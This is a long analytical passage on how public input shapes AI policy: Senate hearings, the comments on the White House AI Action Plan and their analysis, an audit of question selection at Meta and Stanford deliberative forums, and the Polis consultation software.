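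Torney and Prinstein could put the cases in context, but they spoke after the parents, and much of the detail went into the written record. The hearing takes up 30 pages of that record, and the witnesses' prepared statements and written answers fill more than 660. Coons, who was not among the senators listed as present, asked in writing what stops independent researchers from assessing chatbots. Torney (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, replied five weeks after the hearing that the platforms' terms of service create legal uncertainty for people who test them. Journalists who covered only the hearing would have missed this exchange.

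The Oversight of AI hearings had the opposite gap, since none of the 21 witnesses came from an affected family. A committee could avoid both problems by inviting one or two families, someone with data on how often such harms occur, and a company representative, under subpoena if necessary. Senator Josh Hawley had a narrower purpose for his hearing. *ICYMI* (2025), published by his office, says he held it to expose the growing harms that chatbots posed to children. Several senators also used the hearing to promote bills that would make AI companies easier to sue.

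### What chairs chose in 2026

On September 30, 2026, Hawley chaired a hearing on the danger of attacks by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. This time his subcommittee was responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, which shows how much freedom a chair has in choosing a subject. The witnesses included AI researchers, legal scholars and cybersecurity experts, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

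At the hearing, Hawley called for new AI rules, including a law making companies liable for their agents' attacks. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that this put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. He had also ended the 2025 chatbot hearing by arguing that companies would not change until they faced a jury. The witnesses were mostly parents in 2025 and experts in 2026, but he favored the same remedy both times. In these two cases, the choice of witnesses seems to have affected which harms the public heard about more than it affected the chair's preferred response.

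Other organizers chose very different subjects. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a private briefing on AI dangers for senators of both parties on September 16, with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). On December 1 a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery" (House Science Committee, 2026, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*). The title gave witnesses an obvious reason to talk about benefits. A member of Congress who attended only one of these sessions would probably have gotten a lopsided picture.

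Democrats will control the Senate from January 2027 and are debating how to regulate AI quickly. One senator has proposed a select committee on AI (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026), which could put one chair in charge of hearings that several committees now hold separately. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call Schumer's private forums a consequential mistake and want the new majority to work in public. Open hearings would let people see what senators are told, but the chair would still decide whom to invite.

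## The 10,068 comments on the White House AI Action Plan

Anyone could write to the White House when it asked for advice on AI in February 2025, unlike at Senate hearings, where senators decide who testifies. President Trump had ordered an AI Action Plan, a statement of the government's priorities, two weeks earlier. Most respondents wrote about copyright, but the plan published in July did not mention it.

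### What the White House asked

The National Science Foundation published the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) on February 6 on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Before inviting suggestions, the request stated that the plan would set out how to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies.

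The list of suggested topics was much broader. It included risks, regulation, data privacy, intellectual property, chips, energy and export controls, and people could raise any other relevant subject. They had until March 15, a little over five weeks, to comment. Each person or institution could send one named response of up to 15 pages. The only commitment in the request was to take comments "into consideration". In the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), OSTP's Lynne Parker went further and said the administration looked forward to "incorporating" them.

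The law firm Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025) gave an early total, but the government published 10,068 responses on April 24. NITRD, the federal office that collected them, said it had removed duplicate and "non-responsive" submissions. It did not say how many it removed or why the total had grown.

### Who replied

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 755 responses from organizations, including companies, nonprofits, universities and state and local governments. More than 9,000 came from individuals, and nearly all of these raised copyright infringement in the training of AI models.

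Other analysts used language models to sort the responses. The think tank IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counted 9,313 individuals and estimated that about 95% of them wrote about copyright. IFP described over 90% of the individual responses as extremely short, negative and without substance. The remaining 755 responses match IAPP's count, although IFP classed only 721 as coming from organizations.

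*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard paper, puts 9,318 responses under "civil society". That number is similar to IFP's figure for individuals, but the category also includes trade associations, governments and large companies outside technology, such as PepsiCo. Carvão and colleagues also had a model sort the responses into six outlooks, none of which was about copyright. They told the model to prefer the label "Public Interest AI" for comments about consent or creators' rights, so a reader could not tell from the labels alone how many people had written about the same subject.

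In *Listening at Scale* (Meyers, 2025), a Microsoft employee reported that 86% of the responses were negative and that these averaged 227 words. The responses totaled about 4.5 million words, so the negative ones made up less than half of the text. The other responses averaged about 1,800 words.

| Analysis | What it counted | What it set aside |
|---|---|---|
| IAPP | 755 organizations, over 9,000 individuals | Individuals, when comparing most themes with the plan |
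| IFP | 721 organizations, 9,313 individuals | Individuals, in its detailed count of recommendations |
| Carvão and colleagues | 16 "Big Tech", 249 "Small Tech", 9,318 "civil society" | 485 responses they judged unserious, off-topic or vague |
| Meyers | 86% negative responses | None |

These choices make sense for analysts looking for detailed proposals, but they also filter out concerns. One response that Carvão and colleagues discarded said that AI "has no place in the future of America", which is a clear opinion even though it doesn't recommend a specific policy. Meyers noticed that many individuals scored poorly on accuracy and argument, and added a score for passion so he would not accidentally screen them out.

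### What the plan took up and left out

The White House released the 28-page plan on July 23, 2025. IAPP found that it took up three common requests from organizations: AI education and job training, investment in data centers and energy, and collaboration between government and the private sector. The plan also relied heavily on NIST, the federal standards agency. Many organizations supported NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, but the plan called for removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

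Some of the plan's priorities had much less support in the comments. Few organizations had asked for action against "woke AI", which the plan made a top priority. The plan also went further than commenters on export controls, the subject of only 194 of the 4,784 recommendations that IFP extracted. IAPP also counts the plan's pressure on states with restrictive AI laws among the administration's own ideas, but Mintz reports that technology companies had asked for federal rules that would override state laws.

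Three of the organizations' common priorities were missing:

- **Copyright.** The plan gave no guidance, although Trump discussed the subject in his speech announcing it and said enforcement should not go so far that it held back innovation. The omission was therefore probably deliberate.
- **A national privacy law.** The plan contained no legislative priorities, so it was unlikely to propose one whatever the comments said.
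- **Guardrails for high-risk uses of AI.** The plan set no such limits, but it did support testing AI systems and research into how they work. IFP had counted 605 recommendations on gathering evidence of risks, many of which asked for similar work.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the subjects in the plan with those raised by different groups, using topic modeling, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together. Individuals were strongly concerned about AI's effects on life, while other groups focused more on its development. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns.

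Neither comparison shows that companies' comments changed the plan. The administration had already said it wanted to reduce burdens on companies, so it may have agreed with them from the start. The plan's section on education also cited executive orders that Trump had already signed.

Three filters could have contributed to the gap between the comments and the plan: how the request was worded, who chose to respond, and how officials read the comments.

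### Did the wording discourage some concerns?

The wording didn't stop people from raising copyright, and some respondents called for a halt to AI development. But it may have affected how they argued. Both sides of the copyright debate presented a dispute about ownership and pay as a question of national strength. The entertainment industry's joint statement, *Copyright Protection Guardrails Against OpenAI and Google*, says America's AI leadership must not come at the expense of its creative industries. OpenAI argued that applying fair use, an exception to copyright, to AI training was "a matter of national security", according to The Verge's *USA* (2025).

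Nobody recorded who read the request and decided not to reply. An earlier request by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications, drew a wider mix of concerns. Imbue, an AI company, found over 1,200 individual comments on it, and their themes included lost jobs, inequality and bias. Copyright was one item under economic disruption. But the two requests came at different times and asked about different things, so the contrast is weak evidence about how a request's wording affects the replies.

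In September 2025, the Office of Science and Technology Policy made a narrower follow-up request. Its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked people to help identify existing federal laws and regulations. A person worried about a harm that no law covers would have found this hard to answer. Even so, The Trichordist's *Artist Rights Are Innovation, Too!* urged songwriters and other artists to respond and describe how unauthorized use affected their work.

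### Why so many comments were about copyright

OpenAI and Google published their copyright proposals in the week of the March 15 deadline, giving artists a new reason to comment. Many creative workers had commented on AI policy before. KTVZ's *‘Please regulate AI:’ Artists push for U.S. copyright reforms* reports that the US Copyright Office received more than 9,700 comments in the first round of its 2023 inquiry into AI, thousands of them from people in creative professions.

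At least some people used a shared template, which is typical of a comment campaign, an organized effort to send many similar responses to one consultation. In *Comment on Request for Information*, the illustrator Szymczak (2025) introduced himself as "an everyday American who owns a small visual design business". *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two letters that begin almost identically, one from an artist in the animation industry and one from the owner of a small business with clients in entertainment. Several later sentences also match Szymczak's word for word.

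Nobody has established how many responses came from this or any other campaign. Tran and colleagues looked for near-duplicates in 40 federal consultations related to AI and found only 47 pairs. But they had excluded comments under two pages, and they counted only texts that were more than 90% similar, so their test would miss letters that people had rewritten more thoroughly.

A template letter can still be sincere and specific. Szymczak wrote that he found AI systems useful, then asked for creators' consent, a market for licensing their work, and disclosure of training data. If 500 people sent that letter, an official would learn of three proposals that 500 people were willing to sign, but would not have 500 independent pieces of evidence that the proposals would work.

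### Why the count doesn't measure public opinion

The 9,313 individuals who commented chose to respond, and they made up only about one in every 36,000 people in the country. Among such commenters, a small group with strong feelings can easily outnumber a large group that cares little. This is a reason to doubt Carvão and colleagues' description of the comments as "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI".

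Suppose a country has a million people, and 20,000 of them are artists who fear that AI will take their income. One artist in ten sends a comment, which makes 2,000. The other 980,000 people are mostly indifferent, and only one in 5,000 comments, which makes 196. The artists are 2% of the population but write 91% of the comments. In general:

odds in the comments = odds in the population × (response rate of the concerned group / response rate of everyone else)

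About 95% of the individuals who commented on the Action Plan wrote about copyright, or 19 for every one who did not. If people mainly worried about copyright were 100 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up about 16% of the population. If they were 1,000 times as likely, they would make up about 2%. The comments are consistent with both figures, and only a representative poll could show which is closer to the true share.

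The number of responses is also a poor measure of how many people they represent. The entertainment industry's statement, submitted on behalf of many people, counted as one response, as did an anonymous sentence from one person.

The artists' concern is still serious. Under the stakes standard, a group that could lose its livelihood may deserve a place on the agenda even if it is only 2% of the population.

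### How officials read the responses

Officials' reading of the comments left the least evidence. The Administrative Procedure Act requires US agencies to consider public comments before finalizing a binding rule. The Action Plan was an advisory document, so OSTP did not have to explain how it had handled each concern.

The first official summary of the comments left out their main subject, copyright. When OSTP published the responses in April, the White House said their "huge volume" showed Americans' deep interest in AI. Its announcement listed chip manufacturing, supply chains, model development, workforce training and scientific research among the subjects. IFP's estimates imply that about 8,850 of the 10,068 responses concerned copyright.

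A small team could have read every response before the plan was released. Meyers estimated that reading everything would take one person nine or ten weeks of full-time work, and more than 18 weeks passed between the comment deadline and the plan's release. OSTP did not say in its announcements whether anyone read every response.

The influence of evidence is also hard to see. Tran and colleagues counted the citations in comments from the 40 consultations they studied. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. If officials had simply followed the best-documented comments, businesses would not have had an obvious advantage. But citations are a crude measure of evidence, and companies could also lobby officials directly.

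Individuals cited even less than businesses did. The comparison covers only the longer comments from individuals, because Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 comments, about three quarters of those they collected, for being under two pages. At least 8,327 of the excluded comments came from individuals.

### Should the number of comments matter?

US agencies generally treat comments as information, and no law requires them to count the comments for and against a proposal. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to handle public comments in federal jobs, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider volume. They accept that a high count can serve as a "social barometer" of support or opposition, but they worry that it can also hide the few comments that would help officials improve a rule.

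This approach protects people who have a good argument but no campaign behind them. It also removes the reward for sending thousands of copies. If an agency wants to know whether a chemical is safe at a certain dose, one good study should outweigh any number of form letters.

The disadvantage is that officials can dismiss a widely shared concern because the people who hold it have no new evidence. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of AI consultations in three countries, argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens. It found that all three governments relied heavily on their own websites to collect comments, and that there was little evidence of targeted outreach for a 2024 US consultation on open AI models. If an agency recruits few ordinary people and then discounts them for lacking expertise, it will hear mostly from organizations.

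Studies disagree about how much comments influence agencies. According to Tran and colleagues' review, some find that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses have disproportionate influence. Another finds that mass campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules. Both could be true if agencies notice many separate comments but discount copies. A comment cited in a final rule may still have had little influence, since a study of 854 federal rules found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment.

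*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a compromise in which agencies would count form letters as a sign of how much the public cares, without treating each one as independent technical evidence, and would disclose the weight they give to different kinds of comments. This would have suited the Action Plan, because OSTP asked for the "highest priority" actions, and priorities depend partly on what people value. The number of artists who wrote was a good reason for the plan to say how the government would approach the question of whether AI training is fair use, even though it could not settle that question.

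### Duplicates, false names and AI-written comments

When a system gives weight to the number of comments, people have a reason to inflate it. The best-documented recent case involved the counter on Regulations.gov, the federal website for public comments. Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that anyone who attached a file could claim it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site would add that number to its total. When they tested this on a public lands proposal, the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

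The flaw also led reporters to cite 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the real number was a little over 164,000. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form on September 4, 2026, and relabeled the count six days later. The fix stops people from inflating the total, but it removes a way to record that a joint letter has hundreds of signatories. The flaw could not have inflated the figure of 10,068, which is a count of published responses.

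False names are harder to detect from the total number of comments. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments supporting a Trump administration proposal on retirement accounts and found some in the names of dead people. The Action Plan request required names, but IFP found that about 40% of individual responses were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym. The government published them anyway. Some artists may have had good reasons to hide their names from clients, but anonymity makes it hard to check whether one person commented several times.

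The usual way to detect a comment campaign is to use software that groups letters sharing most of their wording. This works less well on AI-written comments, because a chatbot can make the same argument in a thousand different ways. Neither Carvão and colleagues nor Meyers asked their models to look for AI-written responses, so their results don't show how common these were. Detecting them would not show which comments came from real people, since a real person may use a chatbot to express a real concern. For an agency that wants to count people, a false identity is a more serious problem than AI-written prose.

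*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* recommends flagging near-identical AI-generated comments when a single entity submits them to influence a rule. Official practice is still developing. In autumn 2026, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, was seeking public input, and Marcum and Paine offered their data on comment counts to people considering a response. Newhouse (2026) reports in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that agencies are also starting to use AI when they write rules, and that critics fear this will make decisions harder to explain and defend.

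## Choosing questions for the experts at public forums on chatbots and AI agents

A deliberative poll starts with a representative sample of the public, whereas the AI Action Plan consultation received comments only from people who chose to write. Poll participants discuss an issue in small groups, put questions to experts, and answer the same survey before and after the event.

Better recruitment doesn't increase the number of questions a panel can answer. At a forum on chatbots in October 2023, participants proposed 293 questions for one panel of experts, and a moderator picked 11. Researchers later estimated that those 11 represented the participants less well than a random selection would have on average.

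### Meta's forums on generative AI

Meta, which owns Facebook and makes AI chatbots, ran the forum with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people took part over a weekend, in separate national groups in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The polling firm YouGov first interviewed 16,344 people, about a third of whom said they were interested. The organizers invited 3,974 of the interested people, and 39% came. They also surveyed a control group of 1,108 people who did not attend, to check whether any change in opinion came from the event.

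Some self-selection remained because YouGov's panels consist of people who signed up for them, and fewer than one in ten of those interviewed ended up at the forum. To correct the survey averages, YouGov weighted the answers to match each country's population on traits such as age, gender and education, but weighting can't add the questions that absent people would have asked.

The organizers had also set the agenda in advance. Participants discussed 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat users, including whether a chatbot should tell people that it is a bot, draw on their past conversations or be available for romantic relationships. None of the proposals' 12 headings concerned jobs or the criminal use of AI. Asking the experts a question was one of the few ways participants could raise these or other topics outside the agenda.

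Meta and Stanford held a similar forum on AI agents in October 2024. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) lists a control group of 1,033 and five countries: India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The forum's 19 proposals covered subjects such as how agents should remember a user's preferences. Participants generally wanted agents to ask for consent and be open about what they were doing, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford center that houses the lab.

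### From a small group to the panel

Both forums used Stanford's own video platform, which Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe in detail. Software manages the speaking queue and the agenda, so the small groups need no human moderator. A group normally spends its last 15 minutes on questions for the experts:

1. Each participant submits one question.
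2. Everyone ranks the group's questions. The software combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a question more points the higher each person places it.
3. Starting with the top-ranked question, the group suggests improvements and the author edits it.
4. Participants rank the questions again to choose one for the panel, then once more to choose a second. Voting twice is meant to reduce overlap between the two.

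Since July 2020 the platform has shown each participant the questions in a different random order for the first ranking, which should reduce position bias. After the groups finish, a moderator chooses 5 to 15 questions for the panel and sometimes combines ones that are nearly the same.

Ranking questions within groups can remove a widespread concern before the panel's moderator sees it. Suppose each group of ten sends the moderator its two top-ranked questions, and in every group six people care most about privacy and four care most about children's safety. Both questions from every group could then be about privacy. The moderator would receive no questions about children's safety, although it was the main concern of 40% of the participants.

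### A minimum standard for a slate

*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to audit the moderator's choice of questions. Three of its six authors worked at Meta's AI research lab and three at Stanford, so they were assessing forums that their own organizations had run.

Their standard is justified representation (JR), the proportionality rule mentioned earlier. Under JR, if there are n people and k slots, any group of at least n/k people who agree should have a question on the slate that serves them.

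Suppose ten people can put two questions to a panel, so the quota is 10/2, or five people. Six want to ask about children's safety, three about privacy and one about jobs. The JR value is the size of the largest group that one unasked question would serve better than the slate does, divided by the quota. A slate satisfies the rule if its JR value is below 1.

| Subjects of the two questions | Largest group left out | JR value | Satisfies the JR rule? |
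|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and jobs | 6 | 1.2 | No |
| Both on children's safety | 3 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Children's safety and jobs | 3 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Children's safety and privacy | 1 | 0.2 | Yes |

The rule sets only a minimum. It lets the six people take both slots, because the other four are too few to claim one. But it protects sizable minorities, such as the bloc of 110 voters out of 1,000 that got none of the ten slots in the earlier example about the EU code.

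### Estimating what participants wanted to hear

The participants never rated all 293 questions, so De and colleagues had to estimate how much each person would have valued each one. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent the meaning of a text. Two questions with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this:

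similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, a · b is their dot product, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The score is close to 1 for questions that mean nearly the same thing. The researchers assumed that people value a question according to how similar it is to the one they wrote.

For each person, they scored the slate by its single best match. They considered adding up the person's scores for all the questions on the slate instead. But even unrelated questions have some similarity, so the total for several would nearly always exceed the score of any one unasked question, and almost every slate would have passed.

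With scores like these, people no longer fall into neat groups that a slate either serves or doesn't. De and colleagues therefore count a group as neglected if every member's score for some unasked question is higher than any member's score for the slate. If uᵢ(q) is person i's score for an unasked question q, and vᵢ is that person's score for the slate, then:

JR value = (k/n) × the largest number of people with uᵢ(q) > τ and vᵢ ≤ τ

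The largest number is taken over every unasked question q and every possible threshold τ (tau).

### The audit step by step

Suppose the ten people in the earlier example get a slate with one question on privacy and one on jobs. The table shows made-up scores for them. The unasked question is Person 1's question about children's safety.

| Person | Best match on the slate (v) | Match with the unasked question (u) |
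|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The simplest version of the audit works like this:

1. Take one unasked question.
2. Use one person's slate score as the threshold.
3. Count the people whose slate score is at or below the threshold and whose score for the unasked question is above it.
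4. Repeat this for every other person's slate score, then for every other unasked question.
5. Divide the largest count by the quota.

In the table, a threshold of 0.3 gives a group of two people, 0.4 gives four, 0.5 gives six, 0.7 gives five, 0.8 gives two and 1.0 gives none. The largest group has six people, so the JR value is 6/5, or 1.2, unless another unasked question has a larger group. Person 7 also prefers the unasked question but isn't counted in the six, because the slate already serves Person 7 as well as the unasked question would serve Persons 5 and 6.

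For m questions and n people, this method takes about m × n² comparisons, or 25 million for a session with 293 of each. De and colleagues also found a faster method, whose number of steps is proportional to m × n × log n. It sorts people by both scores and lowers the threshold gradually, so it doesn't restart the count each time.

In the example, the faster method starts with the threshold at the highest slate score, 1.0. Nobody's score for the unasked question is above that, so the method rules out Persons 8 and 10, whom the slate serves best, and lowers the threshold to 0.8. Persons 1 and 7 join the group. The method then rules out Person 9 and lowers the threshold to 0.7, and Persons 2, 3 and 4 join, making five. Finally, it removes Person 7 and lowers the threshold to 0.5, and Persons 5 and 6 join, making six.

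Finding the best slate is much harder than checking one. De and colleagues searched for it with an integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each question gets a variable that is 1 if it is on the slate and 0 if it isn't, and exactly k of these variables must be 1. A solver then looks for the slate with the smallest neglected group. No known method does this quickly in every case, so with hundreds of questions it could take too long for a live event.

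### What the audit found

De and colleagues audited 12 sessions. Two came from each of the Meta forums, and eight came from America in One Room, a deliberative poll on US electoral reform in June 2023. They compared the moderator's slate with random selections, the optimized slate, and slates written by a language model. These are the JR values for the four sessions on AI:

| Session | Questions submitted / asked | Moderator | Random (average) | Optimized | Model-written (average) | Model-written (best of 100) |
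|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots 2023, first | 293 / 11 | 2.23 | 1.27 | 0.26 | 1.05 | 0.56 |
| Chatbots 2023, second | 272 / 9 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.05 | 0.56 |
| AI agents 2024, first | 164 / 8 | 1.27 | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| AI agents 2024, second | 175 / 10 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

The first session on chatbots was the worst of the 12. With 293 people and 11 slots, the quota is 26.6, so any group of 27 who agreed should have had a question that served them. A JR value of 2.23 means one unasked question would have better served a group of about 60 people, a fifth of the total. The largest neglected group would have had about 34 people on average with a random slate, and seven with the optimized slate.

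The true figure for the moderator was probably lower than 60. The moderator combined similar questions into several sets and put each set to the panel together, but the audit counted only one question from each set and averaged the results over the possible choices. Counting all the questions would have shrunk the neglected group or left it the same size.

The moderator's slate also broke the JR rule in the first session on AI agents, where one unasked question would have better served 26 people, more than the quota of 20.5. In the other two AI sessions, the moderators' slates satisfied the rule and did clearly better than random selection.

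Moderators broke the rule in four of the eight sessions on electoral reform, and in six of the 12 sessions overall. But three of those four were the narrowest failures possible. In one, the quota was 6.75 and the neglected group had seven people, so the slate would have passed if the group had been one person smaller. The fourth had a JR value of 1.68. Moderators did better than the random average in nine of the 12 sessions, but they occasionally missed a large group.

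### Questions written by a language model

A moderator can also ask a language model to write new questions that summarize what people submitted. De and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the questions from a session and asked it to write a set number of specific, concise questions that covered the submitted ones as fully as possible. They did this 100 times per session, shuffling the order of the submitted questions each time.

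The best of the 100 model-written slates beat the moderator's in all 12 sessions, but the average one did worse than the moderator's in two. The paper's conclusion that model-written slates consistently outperformed the existing process is therefore true of the best slate but not the average one. In the second session on chatbots, one of the two where the average slate did worse, it had a JR value of 1.05, compared with 0.83 for the moderator's. The average value also exceeded 1 in the first chatbot session. An organizer who generates one slate and uses it without an audit could therefore get a less representative slate than a person would have chosen.

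In all four sessions on AI, the optimized slate of participants' own questions beat the best model-written slate, usually by a factor of about two. In the electoral reform sessions, the best model-written slate matched or beat the optimized one six times out of eight. Those sessions had only 48 to 65 questions each, so the optimizer had fewer to choose from. GPT-4o was much weaker than the models available in 2026, which might write better summaries.

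De and colleagues print three of the slates from the first session on electoral reform. The model's questions are tidier than the participants', but most cover two issues at once. One is about which reforms would most reduce both gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favor a party) and partisanship. Such a question can resemble many of the originals and score well, but an expert with two minutes may answer only half of it.

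Using participants' own words also lets people see that a real person asked the question. For questions written by a model, the Stanford platform partly preserves this benefit by showing the moderator which submitted questions are most similar to each new one, so the moderator can credit the people who wrote them.

### How reliable are the scores?

The audit's main weakness is that people may not prefer the questions most similar to their own. For example, a parent might ask whether chatbots store what children type. The audit might give a high score to a question about how stored chats improve the service, because both concern stored conversations, but the answer might not help the parent at all. People may also care more about someone else's question than their own, especially after an hour of discussion.

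De and colleagues tested three embedding models on pairs of questions from Quora, a question-and-answer site, that people had labeled as duplicates or not. The models scored a true duplicate higher than a non-duplicate about 87% of the time. This shows that they can recognize a repeated question, but the audit also uses them to compare questions that are only loosely related. The 2023 forum took place in four languages, and De and colleagues report no separate test of how well the scores work across them.

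The participants never confirmed the scores, because the researchers did the audit after the forums ended. The small groups' rankings could provide a partial check. If people tended to rank questions similar to their own near the top, the scores would be more believable.

The comparison between the moderator and the optimizer also isn't entirely fair. The optimizer searched for the slate with the lowest JR value and was then judged by that same measure, so it was bound to beat any other slate made up of participants' questions. A better test is to score an optimized slate with an embedding model that the optimizer did not use. In the four AI sessions, slates optimized with OpenAI's embedding model had JR values of 0.24 to 0.29 on that model and 0.39 to 0.79 on the other two, all of which satisfy the rule. De and colleagues did not report the moderators' scores on the other two models, so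 it is uncertain whether the moderators' slates that narrowly failed would also fail on those models.

Moderators may have had good reasons for their choices. In the first session on electoral reform, one question on the optimized slate was how to change the voting system "to benefit all Americans". It is close in meaning to many other questions but too vague for an expert to answer well. The moderator's slate included a question about the approximate cost of updating voting machines, which an expert could answer with a number. A moderator might also leave out a question because the briefing materials already answer it or because nobody on the panel knows the subject. De and colleagues did not measure clarity or answerability, so in their audit all such decisions count as a loss of representation. Still, these reasons seem unlikely to fully explain a neglected group of about 60 people, since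 the moderator had many questions to choose from.

The audit also covers only the people whose questions are in the data. It treats each question as one person, and the two chatbot sessions had 565 questions between them. Even if each came from a different person, 980 of the 1,545 participants had no question in either session. De and colleagues don't say whether some of these people never submitted a question or had theirs eliminated in their group's ranking. A slate could therefore have an excellent JR value and still miss a concern that was eliminated at the ranking stage.

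Finally, the JR rule does not consider how serious a question is. In the first chatbot session, 26 people who shared a concern about suicide would have been just below the quota, so the rule would have guaranteed them nothing, nor would it have guaranteed anything to a single participant who had noticed a serious danger that nobody else knew about. A moderator can give such a person a slot, which is an argument for keeping some human discretion even if software proposes the rest of the slate.

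### Does it matter which questions the experts answer?

An experiment by Nesta, a British innovation charity, suggests that the choice of questions may matter less than organizers assume. The experiment tested whether hearing from an expert and asking questions affected what people concluded in a public dialogue, how much they enjoyed it and how worthwhile they found it. The question session made almost no difference.

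The Meta forums changed opinions, but this could have happened without the experts. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) ranked people by their support for a proposal and measured how far they moved in the ranking. On 93% of the survey questions in 2023, participants moved more than the control group did. Participants had also read briefing materials and spent hours in discussion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the expert panels.

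Even if the answers change few minds, the experts and the company can learn from the questions what the public is worried about, especially at an event with a preset agenda, where the survey can only measure opinions on subjects the organizers thought to include. The company could also read all 293 questions after the event, which would make the choice of 11 less important.

High ratings from participants aren't enough to show that a slate of questions was good. Chang and colleagues report that people in all four countries rated the small-group discussions in 2023 above 8 out of 10 on average. But someone in one small group would have known little about what the others had submitted, and so could hardly judge what the moderator had left out.

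### Use of the audit since 2025

In April 2025, Stanford added a tool to its platform that generates slates of questions. Gelauff and colleagues explain that it produces a slate from the groups' questions within minutes, so participants can go straight from their small groups to the expert panel. The organizer can have the tool pick from the submitted questions or write new ones. The tool can also use only the top few questions from each group, which saves effort but leaves out concerns that no group ranked near the top.

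The platform hosted six AI-related events with at least 100 participants between July and December 2025, including one on AI for teenagers and one on AI in public legal aid in Brazil. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes another, with 503 participants from India and the United States. Meta organized it with Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal and other companies. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced another industry-wide forum, with more companies, for later in 2026.

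It is unclear how much these events relied on the tool. Gelauff and colleagues write that they have been able to use AI to optimize the slate presented to experts, but they don't give JR values for any live event. In November 2025, Meta and Stanford held another forum, on AI glasses and other wearables, with 319 US participants. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) says that small groups developed the questions for that forum but doesn't explain how they were chosen.

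Related work is moving toward checks that organizers can adjust. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) sets out seven criteria for selecting arguments for a deliberative poll, with a test for each. For selecting questions, the obvious missing evidence is a trial in which participants see a moderator's slate and an optimized one, without knowing which is which, and say which they would rather hear answered. As of October 2026, Gelauff and colleagues had not reported such a trial.

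## Consultations on AI that use voting software and language models

People at the Stanford forums discussed AI in small groups before choosing questions, but in most online consultations participants never talk to each other. Some organizers use software that collects short statements and finds the ones that different groups agree on. Others collect long written answers, and officials increasingly use language models to sort them.

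### How Polis works

Polis is open-source voting software that activists, journalists and governments have used since 2012. Taiwan used it when deciding how to regulate Uber and Airbnb. Polis' *Motivation* explains that the developers left out threads and direct replies so that a discussion of any size would stay readable.

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes the consultation process. An organizer writes a prompt and can add starting statements. Participants see one statement at a time and agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit their own statements, which the organizer can approve or remove.

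The software picks the next statement at random, but gives some a better chance than others according to this formula:

priority = [a × (1 − s) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

Here a is the estimated share of voters who agree with the statement, s is the share who pass, and N is the number of votes so far. E is higher for statements that help separate people with different opinions. The last factor is 9 for a statement with no votes and 2 after 15 votes, so a statement submitted late has a much better chance of being seen than it would under a popularity ranking.

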